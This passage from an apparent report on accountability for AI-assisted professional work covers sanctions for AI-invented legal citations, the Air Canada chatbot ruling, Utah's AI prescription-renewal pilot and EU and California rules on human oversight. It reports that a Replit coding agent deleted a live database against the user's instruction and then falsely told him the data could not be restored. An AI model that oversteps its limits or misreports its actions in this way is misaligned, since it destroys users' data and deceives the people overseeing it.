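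The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp's court then considered each person separately. It found the paralegal blameless because she had followed instructions and passed everything to the solicitor or the barrister, as a junior should.

The court referred the solicitor to his regulator for his weak response to the warning, and asked the regulator to examine how he had satisfied himself that the barrister was competent for the work. The barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to start them, partly because she was inexperienced and questions remained about the people who had trained her and signed off her pupillage. The court referred her to her own regulator and asked it to look into her supervision.

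Sharp's court decided a second case at the same time. A businessman claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank had done his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 citations in the papers, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge handling the application. The court accepted that the solicitor had been fooled but still referred him to his regulator, because a lawyer can't leave the accuracy of citations to a client. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, since he had not put them before the court.

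Sharp compares a lawyer who relies on AI research to one who relies on a trainee's work. Both are responsible for what they use, but the checks that suit a trainee's work may not be enough for AI research. A supervisor who knows a trainee well might look up only a few of the citations in a draft, whereas Sharp expects lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments. She also doubts that it helps much to follow another tribunal's suggestion and tell an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure.

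### A partner's citations and a colleague's signature

The errors in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, came from a partner rather than from a trainee as in *Ayinde*. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. An experienced lawyer at the firm drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, the partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added the citations it produced. The filed motions contained five false citations.

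| Who | Part in the motions | Why no check took place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, assistant head of the practice group | Added the citations from ChatGPT | He admitted a serious error of judgement | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to licensing authorities |
| Lawyer who drafted, signed and filed | Corrected typing errors in the partner's additions | He did not normally check citations that supervisors added | The same |
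| Head of the practice group | Scanned one motion and did not read the other | He assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it | The same |
| Two other lawyers named on the motions | None | They had not worked on them | Released |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers about AI | Its lawyers ignored its policy | Released |

Three lawyers could have found the errors, but each relied on someone else to catch them. The partner's changes were marked as edits in one motion but were in plain text in the other, so the new citations there looked like the rest of the draft.

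The partner asked the court to punish him alone, but Judge Anna Manasco gave all three lawyers the same sanctions, for different reasons. The partner had ignored repeated warnings and the firm's own rules. The lawyer who signed the motions could have found the problem with a spot check. The head of the group had let his name go on the motions without verifying them or asking anyone else to, and the judge was troubled that he didn't seem to expect his team to do such checks.

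The court did not hold Butler Snow responsible because the firm had acted reasonably. In 2023 it had told its lawyers to get written permission before using AI tools for research and to check all the results by traditional means. After the false citations came to light, it paid another law firm to examine years of its lawyers' filings. But Butler Snow admitted that it needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify what they sign, even if a senior colleague sends it to them. The lawyer who signed didn't know that the partner had used AI, so a policy about AI would not have helped him, but a rule that someone must look up every new citation would have worked wherever the citation came from.

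The type of document also helped the firm. The usual federal rule on false filings makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations in all but exceptional circumstances, but it does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, and both filings were motions of that kind. The judge therefore had to use the court's general power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something close to it, and she found no sign of either by the firm. A firm with equally good policies could have been liable if the false citations had been in a different kind of motion.

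Manasco rejected fines as too weak, reasoning that there would be fewer cases if fines worked. The number of cases doesn't prove this, since nobody knows how many there would have been without fines. But it suggests that the threat of punishment doesn't reliably make senior lawyers check AI output. Supervisors count on that threat to keep human juniors careful.

### Harsher and more varied rulings in 2026

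Penalties in the United States have since ranged from a warning to six-figure sanctions. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports that the court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $100,000 in sanctions in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. One brief cited a 2024 decision, *Berg v. Knox County*. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the only document in the legal database Westlaw that mentioned it was the lawyer's own brief.

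*Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, is the most relevant to firms that want one AI system to check another. The defence lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in response to the court's questions about the first. His client suffered the larger consequence, losing without a trial when the judge entered a default judgment, although only the lawyer could have made the checks. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's costs.

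Delegating the check to other people can also be inadequate. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer relied on his staff to supervise AI-generated work. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the appeals court held that he or another lawyer should have supervised it. The court replaced him, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

Other courts have been milder. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly. In Delaware, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) declined to punish a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, because he explained himself and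 appreciated how serious the matter was. Penalties seem to depend at least as much on repetition and honesty as on the number of errors, though the judges were also using different legal powers.

The false quotations in *Fletcher* would have been harder to catch than the invented cases in *Ayinde*. Nearly all were attributed to real decisions, so checking that each case existed would not have exposed them. A reviewer would have had to search each decision for the quoted words. Elrod writes that AI errors in court filings now often take this form.

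Output from specialist tools still needs to be checked. In January, a judge in Philadelphia imposed a $4,000 sanction on a lawyer over eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research product, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026).

### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known count of such decisions. The database covers cases around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only suspected. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. By 17 May 2026 it was 1,455. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports a total of 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

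The total has therefore tripled in less than ten months, but it grew by about five entries a day both before and after May. Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them, and many of the cases involve people without a lawyer, so this pace doesn't measure how often lawyers submit false filings. In February, Elrod counted only 239 cases in the database that involved hallucinations submitted by US lawyers.

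Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because the database doesn't include filings in which lawyers used AI without a mistake, or those in which nobody noticed one. It also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but may never discover that an AI system overlooked the best argument. Mistakes made outside court are also easy to miss, because a bank or consultancy can often correct them privately.

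The Butler Snow investigation is a rare case in which both the number of fabricated citations and the total number checked are known. The outside firm's 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no fabricated ones beyond the original five. That is roughly 0.2% of the team's citations, but most of the work was apparently done without ChatGPT, so the rate is little help in judging the tool. A random check of 100 citations would have had only about a 19% chance of including any of the five, whereas looking up the partner's new additions would have exposed the problem immediately.

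Tests with chosen questions are a better guide to how often a tool fails. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and co-authors, in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, and the rates apply to the test's questions rather than to everyday research.

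### A chatbot that promised a refund

Air Canada had to answer to a customer for what its chatbot told him. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight after a death in his family and asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, it told him that he could apply within 90 days after the flight. He paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

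Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers before customers saw them, so only proper testing and maintenance could have prevented the error. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

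Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It explained that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Low (2024) identified this passage as one of the two most important in the decision.

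The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt also had to show that the chatbot's statement was false or misleading, that he relied on it and that he lost money as a result, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*.

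The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is famous but carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024), in a paper titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The customer's conversation with the chatbot took place weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's agents. Still, it would be hard to argue that an airline should be responsible for a simple chatbot's promises but not for those of a more capable one.

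### A consultant's report and a deleted database

Two well-known failures in 2025 ended without a court decision. The first involved a report of more than 200 pages that Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a system hosted on the department's cloud account.

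Deloitte should have opened every reference before it delivered the report. The department could have done so too, but it accepted and published the report, and an outside reader found the errors. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee because the contract was for competent work, and it made no difference that the department had hosted the AI model. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the false references broke the contract or whether Deloitte should have disclosed its use of AI from the start.

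The department said the corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations. Butler Snow similarly told the Alabama court that real cases supported the points it had made with false ones. Manasco gave the firm no credit for this, calling it "pure luck". A reader of the Deloitte report could not have known that its recommendations were sound if the evidence cited for them did not exist, though a client who wants only a sound recommendation may reasonably care less about false citations.

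The second failure involved an agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. By his public account, he had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He later restored the data himself, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

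Review could not have prevented the deletion, because the agent acted before anyone saw what it was going to do. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation and did not remove the agent's permission to change the live database. The agent also had no separate copy to work on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and said it would make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

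Lemkin chose and supervised the agent, but Replit designed the default permissions. Services like Replit want to attract users with no programming experience, who might not know that professional developers keep test and live data separate, so it was reasonable for Replit to take most of the blame. A bank that gave an agent the same access would have a much weaker excuse, since it employs people who know the risk.

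### Why employer liability does not cover an AI system

If an associate at an advisory firm gives a client careless advice, the client can usually sue the firm, even if the firm hired, trained and supervised her well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, the client generally must show that the associate committed a legal wrong, that she was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was closely connected with her work. The usual justification is that the firm profits from her work, can reduce the risks and is better able to pay or insure against a loss.

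An AI system does not fit this rule because the law does not treat it as a person. It can't sign an employment contract, owe a duty of care or pay damages, so it can't commit the wrong for which an employer would be liable. Giving it a login, a manager and an employee number, as BNY does, does not change its legal status.

The injured party has to rely on something that a person or an organisation did:

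| Ground | What somebody has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own negligence | The organisation chose, tested or monitored the system carelessly, and this caused a loss | A bank lets an untested agent change live records |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The organisation carelessly gave false information to someone who reasonably relied on it | *Moffatt* |
| Contract | The work was worse than the contract promised | Deloitte's refund, though no court ruled on it |
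| Professional duty | A professional used or submitted work without the checks the profession requires | *Ayinde* and *Johnson* |

Some customers could be worse off when an AI agent makes a mistake than when a person makes the same one. Suppose a bank tests an agent thoroughly and monitors it well, but the agent still gives one customer in 10,000 a wrong figure. A customer who loses money may be unable to prove that the bank was negligent. If a careless employee had given the same figure, the bank would normally have to pay, however well it had supervised her. The customer could recover the loss from the agent's mistake if the contract guaranteed the result or if the law made deployers liable without fault.

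Employer liability still applies to the people who work with the agent. If an employee reviewing the agent's work carelessly approves it, a client harmed by that carelessness may be able to sue the employer. The employer may try to recover some of the loss from the developer, but that depends on their contract, and software suppliers commonly limit what they will pay.

### When is it fair to blame the last reviewer?

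The last reviewer is often the easiest person to blame because her name is on the work. Blaming her is fair if she had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake. The lawyer who signed the Alabama motions had all three. He had access to good legal databases and could have looked up the new citations before filing. His best defence was that his supervisors had never expected him to check their additions. He could still have checked them, but their expectations were a reason to hold the head of the group responsible as well, which the court did.

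Checking a few citations would probably have exposed the problem in the *Flycatcher* brief, where 14 of the 60 cases cited were invented. A reviewer who looked up five at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one invented case, and would then have known to check the rest. A lawyer who looked up none can't plausibly say that the problem was too hard to find.

Time pressure makes the judgement harder. A lawyer from outside a court's area often works with local counsel, who is admitted there and may file documents the outside lawyer wrote. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two. Other courts have been stricter.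 Manasco cites one that punished local counsel who had taken no part in drafting, and another that punished lawyers who had let colleagues use their signatures without seeing the document themselves.

The Delaware outcome seems fairer, provided the late delivery wasn't local counsel's fault. He could have refused to file, so he deserved some criticism, but the others had created the problem and had more time to find it. A lack of resources is a weaker excuse. Sharp accepted that the Haringey charity was overstretched, but the solicitor there only had to follow up a letter that listed the missing cases.

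Many of the errors that agents make in office work are much harder to find than a missing case. In a test by Wiles and colleagues, managers had only a few minutes per document and missed more than half of the planted errors. If most people in a reviewer's position would miss an error, missing it is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. To judge its reviewers fairly, a firm needs to know how many errors a competent person catches in the time allowed.

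Managers who set the workload share the blame when reviewers have too little time. Suppose a proper review of a contract takes half an hour and a manager sends a reviewer 40 contracts a day. That is 20 hours of work, so she can't review most of them properly. She should object, and she may be at fault if she signs without doing so. But the manager has decided, perhaps without realising it, that most contracts will go out with little or no review. Disciplining the reviewer for one bad contract would leave her replacement with the same workload.

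Firms can show who was responsible for a piece of work only if they keep records of who did what. The paralegal in *Ayinde* appeared to have written the dismissive reply to the council because it was sent from her email account, and the first judge had no way of knowing otherwise. The client later allowed the court to see the law centre's internal emails and notes of calls, which showed that the barrister had drafted the reply and the solicitor had approved it. A firm that uses AI agents would need similar records showing which material came from an agent, who checked it, and how much time that person had.

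## What professional rules and regulators require

Professional bodies and regulators try to establish in advance who should check a piece of work, whereas courts usually ask only after it has caused trouble. Most have extended their existing rules on supervising people to cover AI, but regulators in England and Utah have also approved particular AI services and set conditions on what the AI may do.

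### Law firms: rules written for paralegals

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which each US state adapts and enforces. Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervising everyone else who helps, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Both rules require a firm's managers to set up measures that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct, and require direct supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure it.

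A supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it while she could still limit the harm and did nothing. This limit gives little protection to a lawyer who uses AI herself, because no subordinate is involved and her own duties of competence and honesty apply to whatever she files.

In 2012 the ABA changed the heading of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to services as well as people. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, acknowledges that the rule still refers to a person. But it advises lawyers to use the standards for human assistants as a guide and to review an AI system's work as they would a paralegal's.

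The ABA issued its own guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It is advisory, but state regulators can draw on it. Under the opinion, managers should have clear policies on which uses of AI they permit, and supervisors should make sure staff know the risks of the tools they use. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for a specific legal purpose may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it.

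The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large set of contracts. She need not read every contract if she has already tested the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the documents and found them accurate. This is a sensible way to save time, but the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to test. If 3% of the summaries are wrong, a test of 50 has about a 22% chance of finding no errors. The lawyer could then rely on 1,000 summaries of which about 30 are wrong.

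Opinion 512 mainly concerns output that a lawyer reads before she uses it. It is less helpful for supervising an agent that emails the other side or submits a form on its own, because later review can't undo what the agent has done. For such agents, the more useful part of Rule 5.3 is the managers' duty to put measures in place beforehand.

### Auditors: the evidence must still be sufficient

Audit regulators have also kept responsibility with people. According to a July 2024 PCAOB staff report, audit firms said that they used generative AI mostly for administration and research, and that people remained responsible for the work they did with it. The PCAOB's supervision standard, AS 1201, still applies to that work.

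The PCAOB has amended its evidence standards for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The changes cover software that analyses large sets of electronic data, whether or not it uses AI. For example, the standards address how an auditor should investigate transactions that the software flags as unusual. The auditor must also consider whether electronic information that the company obtained from outsiders is reliable. An AI agent that examines every invoice may still produce weak evidence if the invoice file is incomplete.

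The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance works through an example of an AI tool and explains what firms should document about such tools. A review published at the same time found that the six largest audit firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm can show that it approved a tool and that a partner signed the file, but not whether its auditors miss more or fewer errors with the tool.

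### Garfield.Law: a law firm built around an AI system

In 2025, the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose legal services come from an AI system. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The approval process took eight months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

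A client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is still in time and whether the debtor appears solvent, then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can prepare the claim, respond to a defence and put together the documents and written argument for trial.

The system can't propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. This restriction prevents invented citations like those in *Ayinde* more reliably than a warning to check citations would, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer catching them. It has little effect on the system's usefulness in small debt claims, which usually depend on the invoice and the contract, but it would make the system much less useful for an appeal.

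What counts as legal advice is less clear. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield.Law says it gives no advice on the merits of a case, but Legal Futures says the system advises users on whether they have a claim. A system that tells a plumber his claim is out of time is stating a legal conclusion, even if the conclusion follows from a simple rule.

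The client must approve every step, which is a useful check on the facts. A plumber, for example, can confirm the amount, the date and what the customer ordered, but he probably can't tell whether a letter applies the court's rules correctly. Clients depend on the firm's solicitors for that. The SRA requires the firm to name these solicitors, who are responsible for all the system's outputs and anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry a minimum level of insurance.

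Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, told Legal Futures he was tracking all the documents from live claims during the launch. Once he is confident in the system, he plans to check only samples, chosen by risk. The firm's prices make sampling almost unavoidable. At £150 an hour (a hypothetical rate), the whole £7.50 fee would pay for three minutes of a solicitor's time. A named solicitor will therefore be responsible for many letters that no solicitor has read, much as an audit partner is responsible for work she has only sampled.

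### Utah: permission to renew prescriptions

Utah went further by setting aside some of its licensing rules. A state office can temporarily waive regulations so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use AI for 12 months to renew prescriptions, with one possible extension of up to a year. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

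The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. It must escalate cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or involve conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

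The system may renew only medicines on a list of about 190. The list excludes controlled substances and injectables but includes antidepressants and blood thinners, so not every drug on it is low-risk.

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients or renewals covered | When a doctor reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
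| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, for every decision |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total and requires a review of every decision in phase two, but news reports have given different figures. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions for each class of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

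According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase one can end, and reaching 250 patients isn't enough. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a pass mark. The Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that doctors still had to approve every renewal in October 2026.

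These patient numbers are small enough that rare harm may not appear. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error and each patient has one renewal. Doctors who catch every serious error would still have a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250 renewals, and a 29% chance of finding none in the first 1,250. If the system then handled 10,000 renewals a month, about ten would contain a serious error, and a 5–10% sample would include, on average, at most one of them.

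### What the first results show

Utah published results from the first five months in May. Applied to 100 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports come to roughly this:

| The AI's decision | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor found renewal appropriate | 2 |
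| Escalate | Escalation was right | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was too cautious | 9 |

These figures are unusual because they include unnecessary escalations, which most deployers don't publish. They also show that this system often escalates when a doctor thinks it should. But they are weaker evidence about missed problems, because Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might have had no reason to disagree.

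The second opinions also bias the result. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts about a renewal, and this raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. A second doctor might also have doubted some of the renewals that the first accepted. The state has started an independent review, which could test this.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

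Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help the nine patients in 100 whom it escalated unnecessarily, but it could approve renewals for some of the 19 whom it was right to escalate. The state said it was in no rush to make the system less overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

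### Who answers for a renewal

A prescription normally names a doctor who is responsible for it. Under the Utah agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair to the clinician, who may never have seen the case, but it means the named prescriber need not have checked the prescription. At Garfield.Law, by contrast, the named solicitors remain accountable for letters they haven't read.

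Doctronic is responsible for monitoring the system, and patients keep their existing legal remedies. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. But insurance normally pays only when the company is liable, and nobody knows yet when that would be. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't had to decide whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs.

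In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that nobody had consulted the board, and that a refill is a chance to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, but that addresses the safety concern only in phase one. For later phases, the better safeguard is the agreement's requirement that patients see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of refills.

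The state has since changed its procedure. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. In October it approved three more pilots, including one that lets Nolla Health's AI start new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Nolla met the board beforehand, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctors check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly after the fact for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. These thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, which is reasonable if the worst likely outcome is irritated skin.

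The other new pilots let August AI refill medicines and Expect Fitness plan pelvic floor therapy. Each agreement names the state laws that Utah won't enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme. Federal regulators may leave oversight to the state, since the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

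### The EU AI Act: which junior tasks are high-risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. Its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, which include some junior office work but leave out much of it:

| High-risk | Generally not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Drafting a job description |
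| Assessing whether a person can repay a loan | Drafting a credit memo about a company |
| Legal research for a judge | Legal research for a law firm |

IBM's résumé-matching agents would therefore probably be high-risk if the company used them in the EU. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them.

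Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement addresses the risk that a person is present but not checking properly.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work. These duties would make it hard to justify assigning oversight to a new analyst who can't reject the output, or to a manager who has far more to review than she has time for.

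An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, regulators can't enforce Articles 14 and 26 for these systems, so there is no enforcement record to show how much oversight would satisfy them.

### California: no defence that the AI acted alone

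California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like the one the tribunal thought Air Canada was making, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Under AB 316, deployers can still argue that the AI didn't cause the loss, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A customer suing for negligence must still prove carelessness, so the law may not help someone harmed by a well-tested agent's rare mistake.

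### How the rules compare

The rules differ in whom they hold responsible, how much checking they require and what they give permission to:

| Rules | Who must be named or responsible | How much to check | What permission attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Model Rules | The lawyer who uses the work, and in some cases her supervisors | Depends on the tool and task | The lawyer's licence |
| Audit standards | The engagement partner | Enough to support the conclusions | The audit firm |
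| Garfield.Law's authorisation | Named solicitors | All documents at launch, then samples (the founder's plan) | The firm, with limits on the system |
| Utah's Doctronic agreement | The company, plus a named prescriber who may be exempt from discipline | Every decision for 1,250 patients, then 5–10% | One company's system for one task |
| EU AI Act | The deployer assigns competent overseers | No fixed amount | No individual permit for most uses, but duties that depend on the use |
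| AB 316 | Nobody in particular | No requirement | No permission involved |

Utah's approach is the closest to how medical residents are entrusted with tasks, because Doctronic's AI must earn reduced supervision on one defined task. This approach gives regulators the most control over what the system does, but an approval for one version may not suit the next. Mello warns, in a commentary described by TechTarget, that vendors may significantly change a system after its adoption without the same scrutiny. Regular updates are expected under Utah's agreement, but its thresholds are based on the number of patients over the whole pilot, so an update doesn't automatically restart the count.

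Letting the firm or the professional choose the AI system is more flexible. A law firm can change its system without asking the ABA or a court, and it can judge better than a regulator whether the new one suits its work. But outsiders may learn of a bad choice only after a client or a judge finds an error it caused.

### Can sign-off become a formality?

All of these rules except AB 316 rely partly on people to catch mistakes, and people may approve AI work without really checking it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 human oversight policies and argued that people often can't do the oversight these policies require. He warned that the policies let agencies justify flawed systems and shift the blame to the people operating them. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on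 it.

At the software company that doubled its output, for example, an approval without comment would have satisfied a rule requiring only human approval, just as a detailed review would. A signature at least identifies someone who can be asked what she did, but any sanction comes only after the damage.

The EU requires that overseers have the competence and authority to disagree with the AI. The SRA keeps the AI away from a task on which its errors are especially dangerous, so less depends on review. Utah collects data on how often doctors disagree with the AI and has begun to bring in outside evaluators. This approach comes closest to Green's proposal, but a high agreement rate is ambiguous. Doctors could agree with the AI 91% of the time because it is right that often and they check carefully, or because they check carelessly and miss some of its errors.

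A regulator could tell these apart by planting errors in the renewals, but none of the rules described here requires such a test. Doctronic already has to send Utah a monthly report, so the state could ask for the share of planted errors that doctors catch, alongside the agreement rate, before letting the system act without prior review.

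## How checking an AI system should differ from checking a human junior

Most professional bodies have extended their rules for supervising people to cover AI systems, and many managers do the same with their own habits. Whether a habit works for an AI agent depends on what it assumes about the worker:

| Practice | What it assumes | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring on credentials | Competence carries over to similar tasks | Needs changing: test the agent on the firm's own tasks |
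| Probation | Competence carries over, and the worker stays the same | Needs changing: repeat it when the tasks, model or instructions change |
| Spot checks | Errors differ from person to person | Needs changing: sample by type of task, not by worker |
| Questioning the author | Workers know when they are stuck and can explain what they did | Mostly fails: check the record and the sources instead |
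| Feedback | Workers learn from correction | Carries over within a task, but lasting lessons have to go into notes or instructions |
| Discipline | Sanctions and reputation matter to the worker | Fails, except for the people around the agent |
| Growing discretion | Good work in the past predicts good work in future | Carries over, one type of action at a time |

### Hiring on credentials

A firm can infer untested abilities from a law degree, because people who pass law exams can usually also follow instructions and keep track of a week's work. Benchmark scores are the closest thing an AI model has to credentials, but a firm can infer much less from them about untested abilities.

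In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 series of 20 programming requests, reconstructed from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether its work was correct. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests one at a time but only 51% of the full series.

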